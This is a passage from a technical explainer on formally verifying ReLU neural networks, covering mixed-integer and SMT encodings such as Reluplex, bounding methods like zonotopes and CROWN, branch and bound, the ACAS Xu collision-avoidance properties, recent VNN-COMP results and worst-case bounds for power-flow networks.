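- δ ∈ {0, 1}

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If δ = 0, h must be zero and z cannot be positive. For the example network, both sums lie between −2 and 2. The solver maximises h1 + h2 subject to these constraints for each unit, the two equations for z1 and z2, and the limits of the square, and finds a maximum of 2.

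*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) proved that determining whether a ReLU network can reach a given set of outputs is equivalent to solving a linear program with some binary variables, provided that linear constraints also define the input and output sets. Solvers handle the binary variables by branch and bound, fixing some of them and discarding any case that cannot improve on the best value found so far.

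The limits l and u must be correct. If someone entered −0.5 and 0.5 for the example, the program would exclude every input where either sum falls outside that range. It would then report a maximum of 1 for y, half the true figure, and this false bound would appear proven even though the solver had made no mistake. Some encodings replace l and u with one very large constant, which makes this error less likely but usually slows the search.

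### Reluplex

Another approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. To prove a property, an engineer uses the solver to search for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is a solver of this kind for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a trial solution and corrects one violated constraint after another. Reluplex treats each unit's z and h as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU constraint between them. It repairs the violation by adjusting one of the two variables, then repairs any other constraints this change violates. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing that unit five times.

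We can apply the idea by hand to check whether the example network can output 1.5 or more. We start with every variable at zero and raise h1 to 1.5. This gives the required output but is inconsistent with z1 = 0, so we raise z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. Now z2 is 0.5, so h2 must also be 0.5. Every constraint then holds with y = 2, so the input (1, 0.5) shows, without any splitting, that the network can output at least 1.5.

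The next query is whether the output can be 2.5 or more. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2, so each would have to be at least 0.5, and both units would be active. Then y = 2x1, which is at most 2, so no such input exists. This proof needed no splitting either, because the limits on some variables fixed the state of both units. Katz and colleagues found this kind of deduction extremely useful, because after splitting about 10 per cent of the units, the solver could often work out the state of all the others.

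One test compared Reluplex with general-purpose tools on eight simple questions about two collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours. Two SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, answered none of them, and two others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. However, the input being sought existed in all eight cases, so the test measured how quickly each tool could find one, which can be much easier than proving that none exists.

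### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also showed that the underlying problem, deciding whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It also means that every other problem with such certificates can be translated into this one.

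The second part of the proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Give the network one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not c" with 1 − c. For a clause whose three terms are q1, q2 and q3, compute

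1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. These values add up to the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true, so anyone who could decide whether the network can output that sum could solve 3-SAT.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, or very close to it. The published proof has a gap here because the check that Katz and colleagues add also accepts 0.5. With every input at 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so even a formula that can never be true passes. The gap is easy to close with a second output that sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs and is required to be zero. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and is positive otherwise.

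The certificate needs a similar fix. Katz and colleagues use the input as the certificate, but they do not show that it has few enough digits to check quickly. A list of the active units works better because it fixes every unit's state and leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

A safety proof has to show that no input causes a violation, which is harder to certify than the existence of one. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once on the offending input, but there is no known short certificate of the absence of violations that works for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

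The number of linear regions can also grow exponentially. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and compute

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Applying the same formula to the result gives four pieces, and each further repetition doubles the number. A network that does this 150 times has 300 units and 2^150 regions, or about 10^45, but its image is just [0, 1]. Both pieces of the first step have [0, 1] as their image, so an algorithm that merges pieces with the same image before continuing can compute the network's image in 150 easy steps, despite the number of regions.

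Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, these results imply that every complete tool will be impractically slow on some networks. But the results describe how the worst case grows with network size, so they do not show that any particular network is hard.

A network with few inputs also has far fewer regions than its number of units might suggest. Fifty flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 parts, so a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units has at most about 2 × 10^38 regions, compared with 2 × 10^90 patterns of active units. That limit is still useless for planning a computation, and it can be far above the real number, as the 421 stars in Tran and colleagues' test show.

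A network's size is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to verify, because the difficulty depends partly on how the weights express the function. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test set made with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but its properties are harder to verify. It does this by converting non-switching units into switching ones. Another test set in the competition consists of 3-SAT formulas translated into networks. The organisers know in advance which formulas can be true, so they can use these networks to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

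### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tested exact methods mostly on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes, compared with more than two gigabytes for the original table.

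Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each and about 13,000 parameters. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

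Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, φ1 to φ10. In the table below, a property's share of the domain is the volume of inputs it covers divided by the volume of φ7's input box. That box covers distances of 0 to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. The times are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex gave an answer.

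| Property | Requirement | Share of domain | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 0.02% | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| φ2 | Same situations: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 0.02% | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 0.000002% | 42 | Proved | 8 |
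| φ4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: advice is not "clear of conflict" | 0 (one exact heading) | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: advice is "strong right" | 0.0000006% | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: advice is "clear of conflict" | 0.05% | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: advice is never a strong turn | 100% | 1 | Timed out | – |
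| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0.1% | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": advice is "strong left" | 0.000003% | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: advice is "clear of conflict" | 0.003% | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Only φ7 covers the whole input domain, and it was the only property on which Reluplex got no answer for any network. It concerns only one of the 45 networks, the one for 100 seconds of vertical separation and previous advice of "clear of conflict". The other nine properties each cover about a thousandth of the domain or less. They are still useful, because situations such as a head-on approach are important despite their small volume, but proving them leaves nearly all of a network's behaviour unexamined.

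Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that small changes to any input in the domain cause only small changes in the scores. This requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and they succeeded only on small networks.

The developers decided that the networks' behaviour in violating φ2 was acceptable and that the property was too strict. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. For φ8, the solver found a violating input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

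The runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing in total. Two years later, Tran and colleagues reported that exact star sets were on average 19 times faster than Reluplex on a selection of these properties. Much of that gain came from running their program on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex did not run in parallel. In one case, star sets took 790 seconds on a single core and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, star sets took 80 seconds.

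Current tools are much faster. The 2026 competition tested φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all of them and found that the property holds in 139 cases and is violated in 47. One of the questions was φ7, which covers the whole domain of one network. Reluplex failed to answer it in 2017, but it now takes less than two minutes. These tools compute proved bounds and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. A deliberately simple entry that never splits answered 92 of the 186 questions.

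Agreement among the three tools matters because verifiers have bugs. Three other entrants received penalties on the same questions for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but they do not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal.

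Rounding is a further weakness. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The 2026 organisers warn that many verifiers still assume exact arithmetic, so their results can differ from the running network's for an input very close to the limit of a property.

Tools have also verified other small networks over their entire domains. A set of 12 questions called cersyve concerns networks that certify the safety of control systems with two to six state variables, and the properties must hold for every state in a bounded region. Three tools answered all 12. Results are worse for networks with thousands of inputs, even over small neighbourhoods. For two networks that classify colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the best tool settled 160 of 200 local robustness questions within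 100 seconds each. Each question covered only the immediate surroundings of a single photograph, though the proposers had removed the easiest cases beforehand.

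## Proved outer bounds and how splitting tightens them

The verifiers that now answer the ACAS Xu questions within two minutes use outer bounds instead of listing linear regions. Bounds are quick to compute because they leave out some of the dependence between a network's units, which also makes them loose. The methods below differ mainly in how much of that dependence they keep.

### Interval arithmetic

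The simplest method replaces every number in the network with an interval. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper limits of values with positive weights and the lower limits of values with negative weights. The lower limit does the reverse. For a ReLU unit whose sum lies in [l, u], the rule is

[l, u] → [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, a paper on a verifier from the French research agency CEA, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) estimate that computing the bounds takes about two operations for each operation in an ordinary run of the network.

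In the example network, both sums lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2] and interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] as the bound on y = h1 + h2. The true image is [0, 2]. The output could reach 4 only if h1 and h2 were both 2 at the same input, but h1 = 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 = 2 only at (1, −1). The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent. For the same reason, it gives [−2, 2] for x − x when x lies in [−1, 1], although x − x is always zero.

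The error can grow very quickly with depth. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5), introduced earlier, maps [0, 1] onto itself however many times a network applies it. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after one application, [−6, 4] after two and [−2046, 1024] after ten.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* describes each value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared "noise symbols" ε1, ε2, ..., each ranging from −1 to 1. Because different values share the same symbols, terms can cancel, so x − x is now exactly zero. Weighted sums introduce no error. In the example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2.

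A ReLU unit that is always active leaves its value unchanged, and one that is always inactive returns zero. A unit is *unstable* if its sum might be positive or negative, so that l < 0 < u. The rule for an unstable unit adds a new symbol:

h = az + b/2 + (b/2)ε_new, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l)

As ε_new varies, h covers a band between the parallel lines az and az + b, and the graph of ReLU lies inside that band. In the example a = 1/2 and b = 1 for both units. Adding them gives

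y = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2

The symbol ε2 cancels, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper limit is tighter than the 4 from intervals, but the lower limit is looser than their 0 because the band extends below zero. PyRAT runs both methods by default and intersects the results, which gives [0, 3] here.

PyRAT can also add the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for each unstable unit. To find a lower limit for y, it subtracts a non-negative multiple of each constrained quantity and minimises what remains. In the example, subtracting λ(h1 + h2) from y leaves (1 − λ)y, whose smallest value under the zonotope is −(1 − λ) when λ is at most 1. The lower limit is therefore −1 for λ = 0, −0.5 for λ = 0.5 and 0 for λ = 1. Every non-negative multiplier gives a valid limit, so the program can search for good multipliers with ordinary gradient methods and stop at any point.

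Shared symbols help when a property compares two outputs, as most of the ACAS Xu properties do. Lemesle and colleagues give the example of proving y0 ≤ y1 when y0 = 3ε0 + 2ε1 − 2 and y1 = ε0 + 2ε1. The separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they are not enough to prove the property. The difference y0 − y1 is 2ε0 − 2, which is never positive, so the property holds.

For the repeated function t, zonotopes give exactly [0, 1] at every step. This extra precision takes more computation, because each unstable unit adds a symbol, which slows every later layer. PyRAT can merge symbols to limit their number, which loosens the bound but keeps it sound.

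### Linear lower and upper bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, bound each unit between two lines that need not be parallel. For an unstable unit the rule is

λz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1

To find an upper bound on an output, the program works backwards through the network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
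3. Express the result in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of this linear expression on the domain. For a box, this means setting each input to one end of its range.

The lines depend on l and u, so the program first bounds the units of each earlier layer in the same way.

In the example, the upper lines are h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Choosing λ = 0 for the lower lines gives y ≥ 0, so the bound is [0, 3].

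The choice of λ can greatly affect the bound. For one application of t, with x between 0 and 1, the upper bound is 2x − 4λ(x − 0.5). Its largest value is 2 if λ is 0 or 1, but 1, the true maximum, if λ is 0.5. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the units together by gradient ascent. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The same approach works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no linear regions to enumerate.

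### Semidefinite relaxations

No choice of lines can lower the bound of 3 in the example. The tightest convex shape around the graph of one ReLU unit is the triangle bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. At the input (1, 0), both sums are 1, and h1 = h2 = 1.5 lies inside both triangles. Any method that relaxes the units separately in this way therefore cannot rule out y = 3.

*Semidefinite relaxations* keep some information about pairs of units. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output h, but the last one contains products of variables. The method collects these products in a matrix. Any matrix that comes from an actual run of the network is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

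For the example, this lowers the upper bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Adding the two product equations and writing d for h1 − h2 gives y² + d² = 2x1y + 2x2d. Since x1 and x2 are at most 1 in absolute value, (y − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² is at most 2, so y cannot exceed 1 + √2.

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and unit, so 10,000 units give about 100 million entries. The leading verifiers use linear bounds instead, because graphics processors can compute them quickly and splitting can make up for their looseness.

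### How the error grows

The gap between an unstable unit's upper line and its true value is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). This gap is 1 for the range [−2, 2] and 0.1 for [−0.2, 0.2], which is a tenth as wide.

Errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next. If they widen a unit's range from [−0.5, 1.5] to [−1, 2], its gap grows from 0.375 to 0.67. They can also make an always-active unit appear unstable. A unit with a true range of [0.2, 1] should have no gap, but a computed range of [−0.3, 1.5] gives it a gap of 0.25. Later weights multiply these gaps. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) calls this accumulation the wrapping effect and notes that it depends strongly on the size of the input set.

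This is one reason whole-domain questions are harder than local ones. In the small neighbourhood of (−0.5, 0) considered earlier, both units of the example are always inactive, and even interval arithmetic gives the exact answer, y = 0. Over the whole square, both units are unstable. In larger networks too, most units are stable in a small neighbourhood, but nearly every useful unit is unstable over the whole domain, because a unit that never switches adds no nonlinearity.

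### Splitting the domain

Smaller input sets give tighter bounds, so splitting the domain and bounding each piece improves the result. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, divided a controller's inputs into a grid of small boxes and enclosed the outputs for each box by linear programming. The union of the enclosures contains the whole image and can follow its shape more closely than a single box. But a uniform grid divides the easy parts of the domain as finely as the hard ones, and it becomes impractically large when a network has many inputs.

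*Branch and bound* splits only where it has to. To check whether a property holds, a verifier does the following:

1. Compute a bound for the whole problem. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Run the network on promising inputs, such as the one where the bound is worst. If a real output violates the property, stop and report that input.
3. Split the problem into two or more parts that together cover it.
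4. Bound each part, discard those on which the property is now proved, and put the rest in a queue.
5. Take a part from the queue and repeat from step 2, until the queue is empty or time runs out.

Suppose we want to know whether y ever exceeds 2.5 in the example network. The upper bound over the whole square is 3, which is too loose to rule this out. Running the network at (1, 0), where the bound is worst, gives only 2, so that point is not a counterexample. Splitting the square at x1 = 0 brings the bound for the left half to 2.5 or below. Splitting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 does the same for the two remaining pieces, which proves that y never exceeds 2.5 anywhere in the square.

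| Part of the square | Range of z1 and z2 | Upper line for each unit | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −2 to 2 | z/2 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | −2 to 1 | (z + 2)/3 | 4/3 |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −1 to 2 | 2(z + 1)/3 | 8/3 |
| 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 0.6(z + 1) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 0.8(z + 0.5) | 2.4 |

The first split lowers the upper bound for the whole square from 3 to 8/3, and the second lowers it to 2.4, which answers the question.

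### Splitting on units

y is at most 2, but splitting the input ranges can never prove it. Every box that contains the corner (1, 1), however small, has inputs on both sides of the line x1 = x2, where the second unit switches. The unit is therefore unstable in that box, so the bound stays slightly above 2.

Splitting on the sign of a unit's sum avoids this difficulty. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y ≤ z2/2 + 1, which is at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 and the bound is still 3. Splitting this second case on z2 gives y = 2x1 when both sums are positive and y = x1 + x2 when only z1 is. Both are at most 2, so the bound is now exact. The first split did not improve the overall bound, which is common in larger searches too.

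Once every sign is fixed, a linear program can decide the case. Splitting on units is therefore complete, at least with exact arithmetic, though it may take exponential time. The sign conditions also restrict the inputs. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that add these conditions to the linear bounds, much as PyRAT's multipliers do for zonotopes.

PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller problems and on units for larger ReLU networks. A problem with five inputs has few ranges to split, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph once would create 2^3072 boxes.

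### Choosing the next split

A good choice of split can greatly reduce the computation a verifier needs. A verifier that splits on inputs can use the coefficients in its linear bound to choose which input to split. In y ≤ x1 + 2, the coefficient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, which suggests cutting x1. Cutting at x2 = 0 instead gives a bound of 8/3 on both halves, which is too loose to settle the question about 2.5 on either one. The best cut also depends on the bounding method. With interval arithmetic, cutting x1 leaves the bound at 4, while cutting x2 lowers it to 3.

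To choose which unit to split, a verifier could bound both cases for every unit and keep the best split, but this would take far too long in a large network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes a common shortcut. The dual form of the bounding problem, in which multipliers replace the original variables, expresses the bound as a sum with a term for each unit. These terms, already computed in the bounding step, indicate how much each unit's relaxation adds to the bound. The verifier splits the unit with the largest estimated effect. A poor estimate can slow the verifier but cannot make the result wrong, because the cases still cover every input.

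Verifiers can also shrink a part before splitting it. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues use linear constraints to remove inputs that need no further work. In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2 proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Only the strip where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 remains, and recomputing the bound there gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without a split. The developers of α,β-CROWN added the technique in 2025. They told Kaulen and colleagues that it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying networks that certify a controller's stability.

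### What an unfinished run proves

Even if branch and bound stops early, the largest upper bound among all the parts is a proved upper bound for the whole domain. In the example, stopping after the first split would still prove that y never exceeds 8/3. Since y equals 2 at (1, 0), the true maximum lies between 2 and 8/3. The limit of 3 metres per second described earlier for the largest highway motion predictor was a partial result of this kind.

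An unfinished run may also have proved the property on part of the domain. In the example, the first split proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0. An engineer could restrict the system to that half, or concentrate testing on the other. Cases defined by the signs of hidden units are harder to translate into operating limits, but a monitor can identify an input's case by running the network and checking the signs.

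Tools often discard information about how much of the domain was left undecided. When PyRAT can't answer "true" or "false", it returns only "unknown" or "timeout". To get a numerical bound, it is better to ask for one directly than to test a single threshold.

Branch and bound also has to split a whole domain into more parts than a local region before the bounds become tight. A single difficult corner can keep the queue from emptying, even though a local question about another part of the domain would never involve that corner.

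### Bounding only the boundary of the domain

For some networks, a verifier only needs to check the boundary of the input domain. Liang and colleagues use the fact that a *homeomorphism*, a continuous one-to-one function whose inverse is also continuous, maps the boundary of its domain onto the boundary of its image. If the outputs from the boundary all lie in the safe set S, and S has no holes, the outputs from the interior must lie in S too.

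Their first example has two inputs, two outputs and five hidden units. Dividing the whole input square finely enough would take 10,000 small boxes, but 400 short segments along its four sides were enough. This advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If each of n input ranges is divided into k parts, the full domain has k^n boxes and its boundary has 2n × k^(n−1) pieces, so using only the boundary reduces the count by a factor of k/(2n). With 100 divisions, this factor is 25 for two inputs and 10 for five. With ten divisions and five inputs, it is 1, so the boundary has as many pieces as the full domain.

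The method has strict conditions. The network must have as many outputs as inputs, which rules out the running example and nearly all image classifiers. Some designs, such as invertible residual networks, are one-to-one by construction. For others, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' rates of change, is never zero. This test requires smooth units, so it does not work for ReLU networks.

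Two details of the published argument need correction. A non-zero determinant does not guarantee that a function is one-to-one over the whole domain, since the function may wrap around and cover the same outputs twice. The safety conclusion still holds because it needs only that interior inputs never produce outputs on the edge of the image, which a non-zero determinant does guarantee. The condition on S is a more serious problem. The paper requires S to be simply connected, which means that any loop in it can shrink to a point within S. This rules out holes when there are two outputs, but it allows cavities when there are three or more. For example, a hollow ball is simply connected, but outputs from the domain's boundary could lie in its shell while outputs from the interior fall into the cavity, outside S. S must therefore have no such cavity, which is true of every convex set, including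 boxes.

If the determinant is zero somewhere, the method can still exclude part of the interior from the analysis. In a second example, with seven hidden units, Liang and colleagues divided the square into 40,000 boxes and found that 31,473 passed the determinant test. The other 8,527 still need analysis, along with the boundary.

### Global robustness

Bounds on the image limit how large an output can be, but not how suddenly it can change. A car's cruise control should not brake sharply because a sensor reading moved by a tiny amount, even if both the old and the new command are individually safe. *Global robustness* states this requirement for the whole domain. For given r and δ, it requires that

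|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in X whose coordinates each differ by at most r

Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs, but here both can vary, so a verifier must consider two runs of the network at once. Bounding the runs separately gives a loose bound on how much the outputs can differ. In the example, linear bounds place each output in [0, 3], so the proved bound on the difference is 3 no matter how small r is. The true maximum is 2r for r at most 1.

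It is better to bound the difference between the two runs, written Δ, directly. Both Δz1 and Δz2 lie between −2r and 2r. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz, which gives Δh ≤ (Δz + 2r)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives Δy ≤ Δx1 + 2r, which is at most 3r.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits on the signs of these differences instead of the signs of individual units. This makes the bound in the example exact. If Δz1 and Δz2 are both positive, then Δy ≤ Δz1 + Δz2 = 2Δx1 ≤ 2r. If only one is positive, Δy is at most that difference, which is also at most 2r. If neither is positive, Δy is at most 0.

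In tests on 817 problems involving ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, SABRE solved more problems in less time than methods that split individual units. SABRE is still incomplete because, even when the sign of every difference is known, Δh can be anything from 0 to Δz, depending on where the two inputs lie. It may therefore report a pair of inputs that doesn't violate the property, but running the network on both inputs reveals the false alarm.

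A global robustness proof can also turn a finite set of runs into a proved bound on the image. In the example with r = 0.1, outputs of nearby inputs differ by at most 0.2. Every input in the square is within 0.1, in each coordinate, of a point on a 121-point grid with spacing 0.2. The largest output on the grid is 2, so y cannot exceed 2.2 anywhere in the square. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

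### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Researchers compare verifiers each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The questions are grouped into sets called benchmarks, and the time limits within each set normally total no more than six hours.

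Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. The regular benchmarks contained 2,699 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of them, or 95 per cent, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN left open concerned image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on the same design, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound.

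The table shows the best result for selected benchmarks in 2025, leaving out a higher count for CIFAR-100 that included wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs covered by one question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| TLL (randomly generated networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Whole square | 32 of 32 |
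| SAT ReLU (logic formulas) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | Whole box | 100 of 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Mostly a small part | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Surroundings of one image | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Surroundings of one image | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Surroundings of one image | 175 of 200 |
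| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, which is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units stable. The transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their benchmark's proposers had removed the questions that simple methods could answer.

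The whole-domain successes involve special kinds of networks. The TLL networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. The SAT ReLU networks have up to 100 inputs but just one hidden layer. The cersyve networks are closer to a real safety problem. Each combines a safety certificate with the controller and a model of the machine, and the verifier must prove that a system starting in a safe state stays in one. Half of the 12 certificates were faulty. Only α,β-CROWN answered all 12 questions in 2025, but three tools did in 2026.

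The July 2026 edition was larger, with 11 teams, 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The regular benchmarks contained 3,373 questions, and the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. Vibecheck came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions, up from α,β-CROWN's 129 the year before.

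Questions about a whole domain were still rare, making up about 4 per cent of the regular questions. Cersyve, TLL and SAT ReLU contributed 144, and one ACAS Xu property added another. Cersyve was proposed partly because most other benchmarks cover only small disturbances around data points or part of the state space.

Developers can train networks to be easier to bound, but this lowers their accuracy and does not remove the difficulty. A new 2026 benchmark used image classifiers trained this way. Before the competition, its proposer gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local robustness questions about six such networks, and the verifier ran out of time on 2,994. For one network, it ran out of time on 14 per cent of the questions. The four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified between 57 and 85 per cent of test images correctly.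 The verifier could prove both correctness and robustness for only 35 to 66 per cent.

The 2026 organisers also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new language for stating properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, the old version could not express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network, such as global robustness. A separate contest, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), covers networks that control machines, so its tools must bound the behaviour of the network and the machine together. Engineers can also run the winning verifier from MATLAB, which has had an interface to it since its first release of 2026. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to do this.

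## A power-grid network bounded over its whole domain

Questions about a network's whole input domain are rare in the verification competitions, but power engineers have asked them since 2020 because a grid operator needs to know the worst instruction a network could give under any permitted demand.

Grid operators repeatedly solve the *optimal power flow* problem. They choose each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping every generator, line and voltage within its physical limits. Suppose a city needs d megawatts (MW). A cheap distant generator can supply it over a line that carries at most 60 MW, and an expensive local generator provides the rest. The best setting for the cheap generator is d − ReLU(d − 60). A network that learned d − ReLU(d − 63) would be right for every demand up to 60 MW, but would overload the line by 3 MW for every demand above 63 MW.

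Operators want networks for this task because they must examine many scenarios as demand and renewable generation change. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, say networks are 100 to 1,000 times faster than conventional solvers. But a network could choose a setting that pushes equipment past its limits, and Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, warn that this can jeopardise the security of the grid.

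### Worst cases over a box of loads

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed worst cases for DC optimal power flow, a simplified version of the problem. The grid still carries alternating current, but the simplification holds voltage magnitudes constant, which makes the flow on each line a linear function of generation and demand.

The inputs are the loads at the grid's connection points, or *buses*. Each load can vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum, so the domain is a box. The network sets every generator except one, the *slack* generator, which produces whatever is needed to balance supply and demand. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 units. The team drew 100,000 combinations of loads, trained the networks on 80 per cent of them, and averaged the results of five networks for each of seven test grids.

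They looked for three kinds of worst case:

- the largest violation of a generator or line limit
- the largest distance between a predicted generator setting and the optimal one, as a share of that generator's range
- the largest excess cost compared with the optimum.

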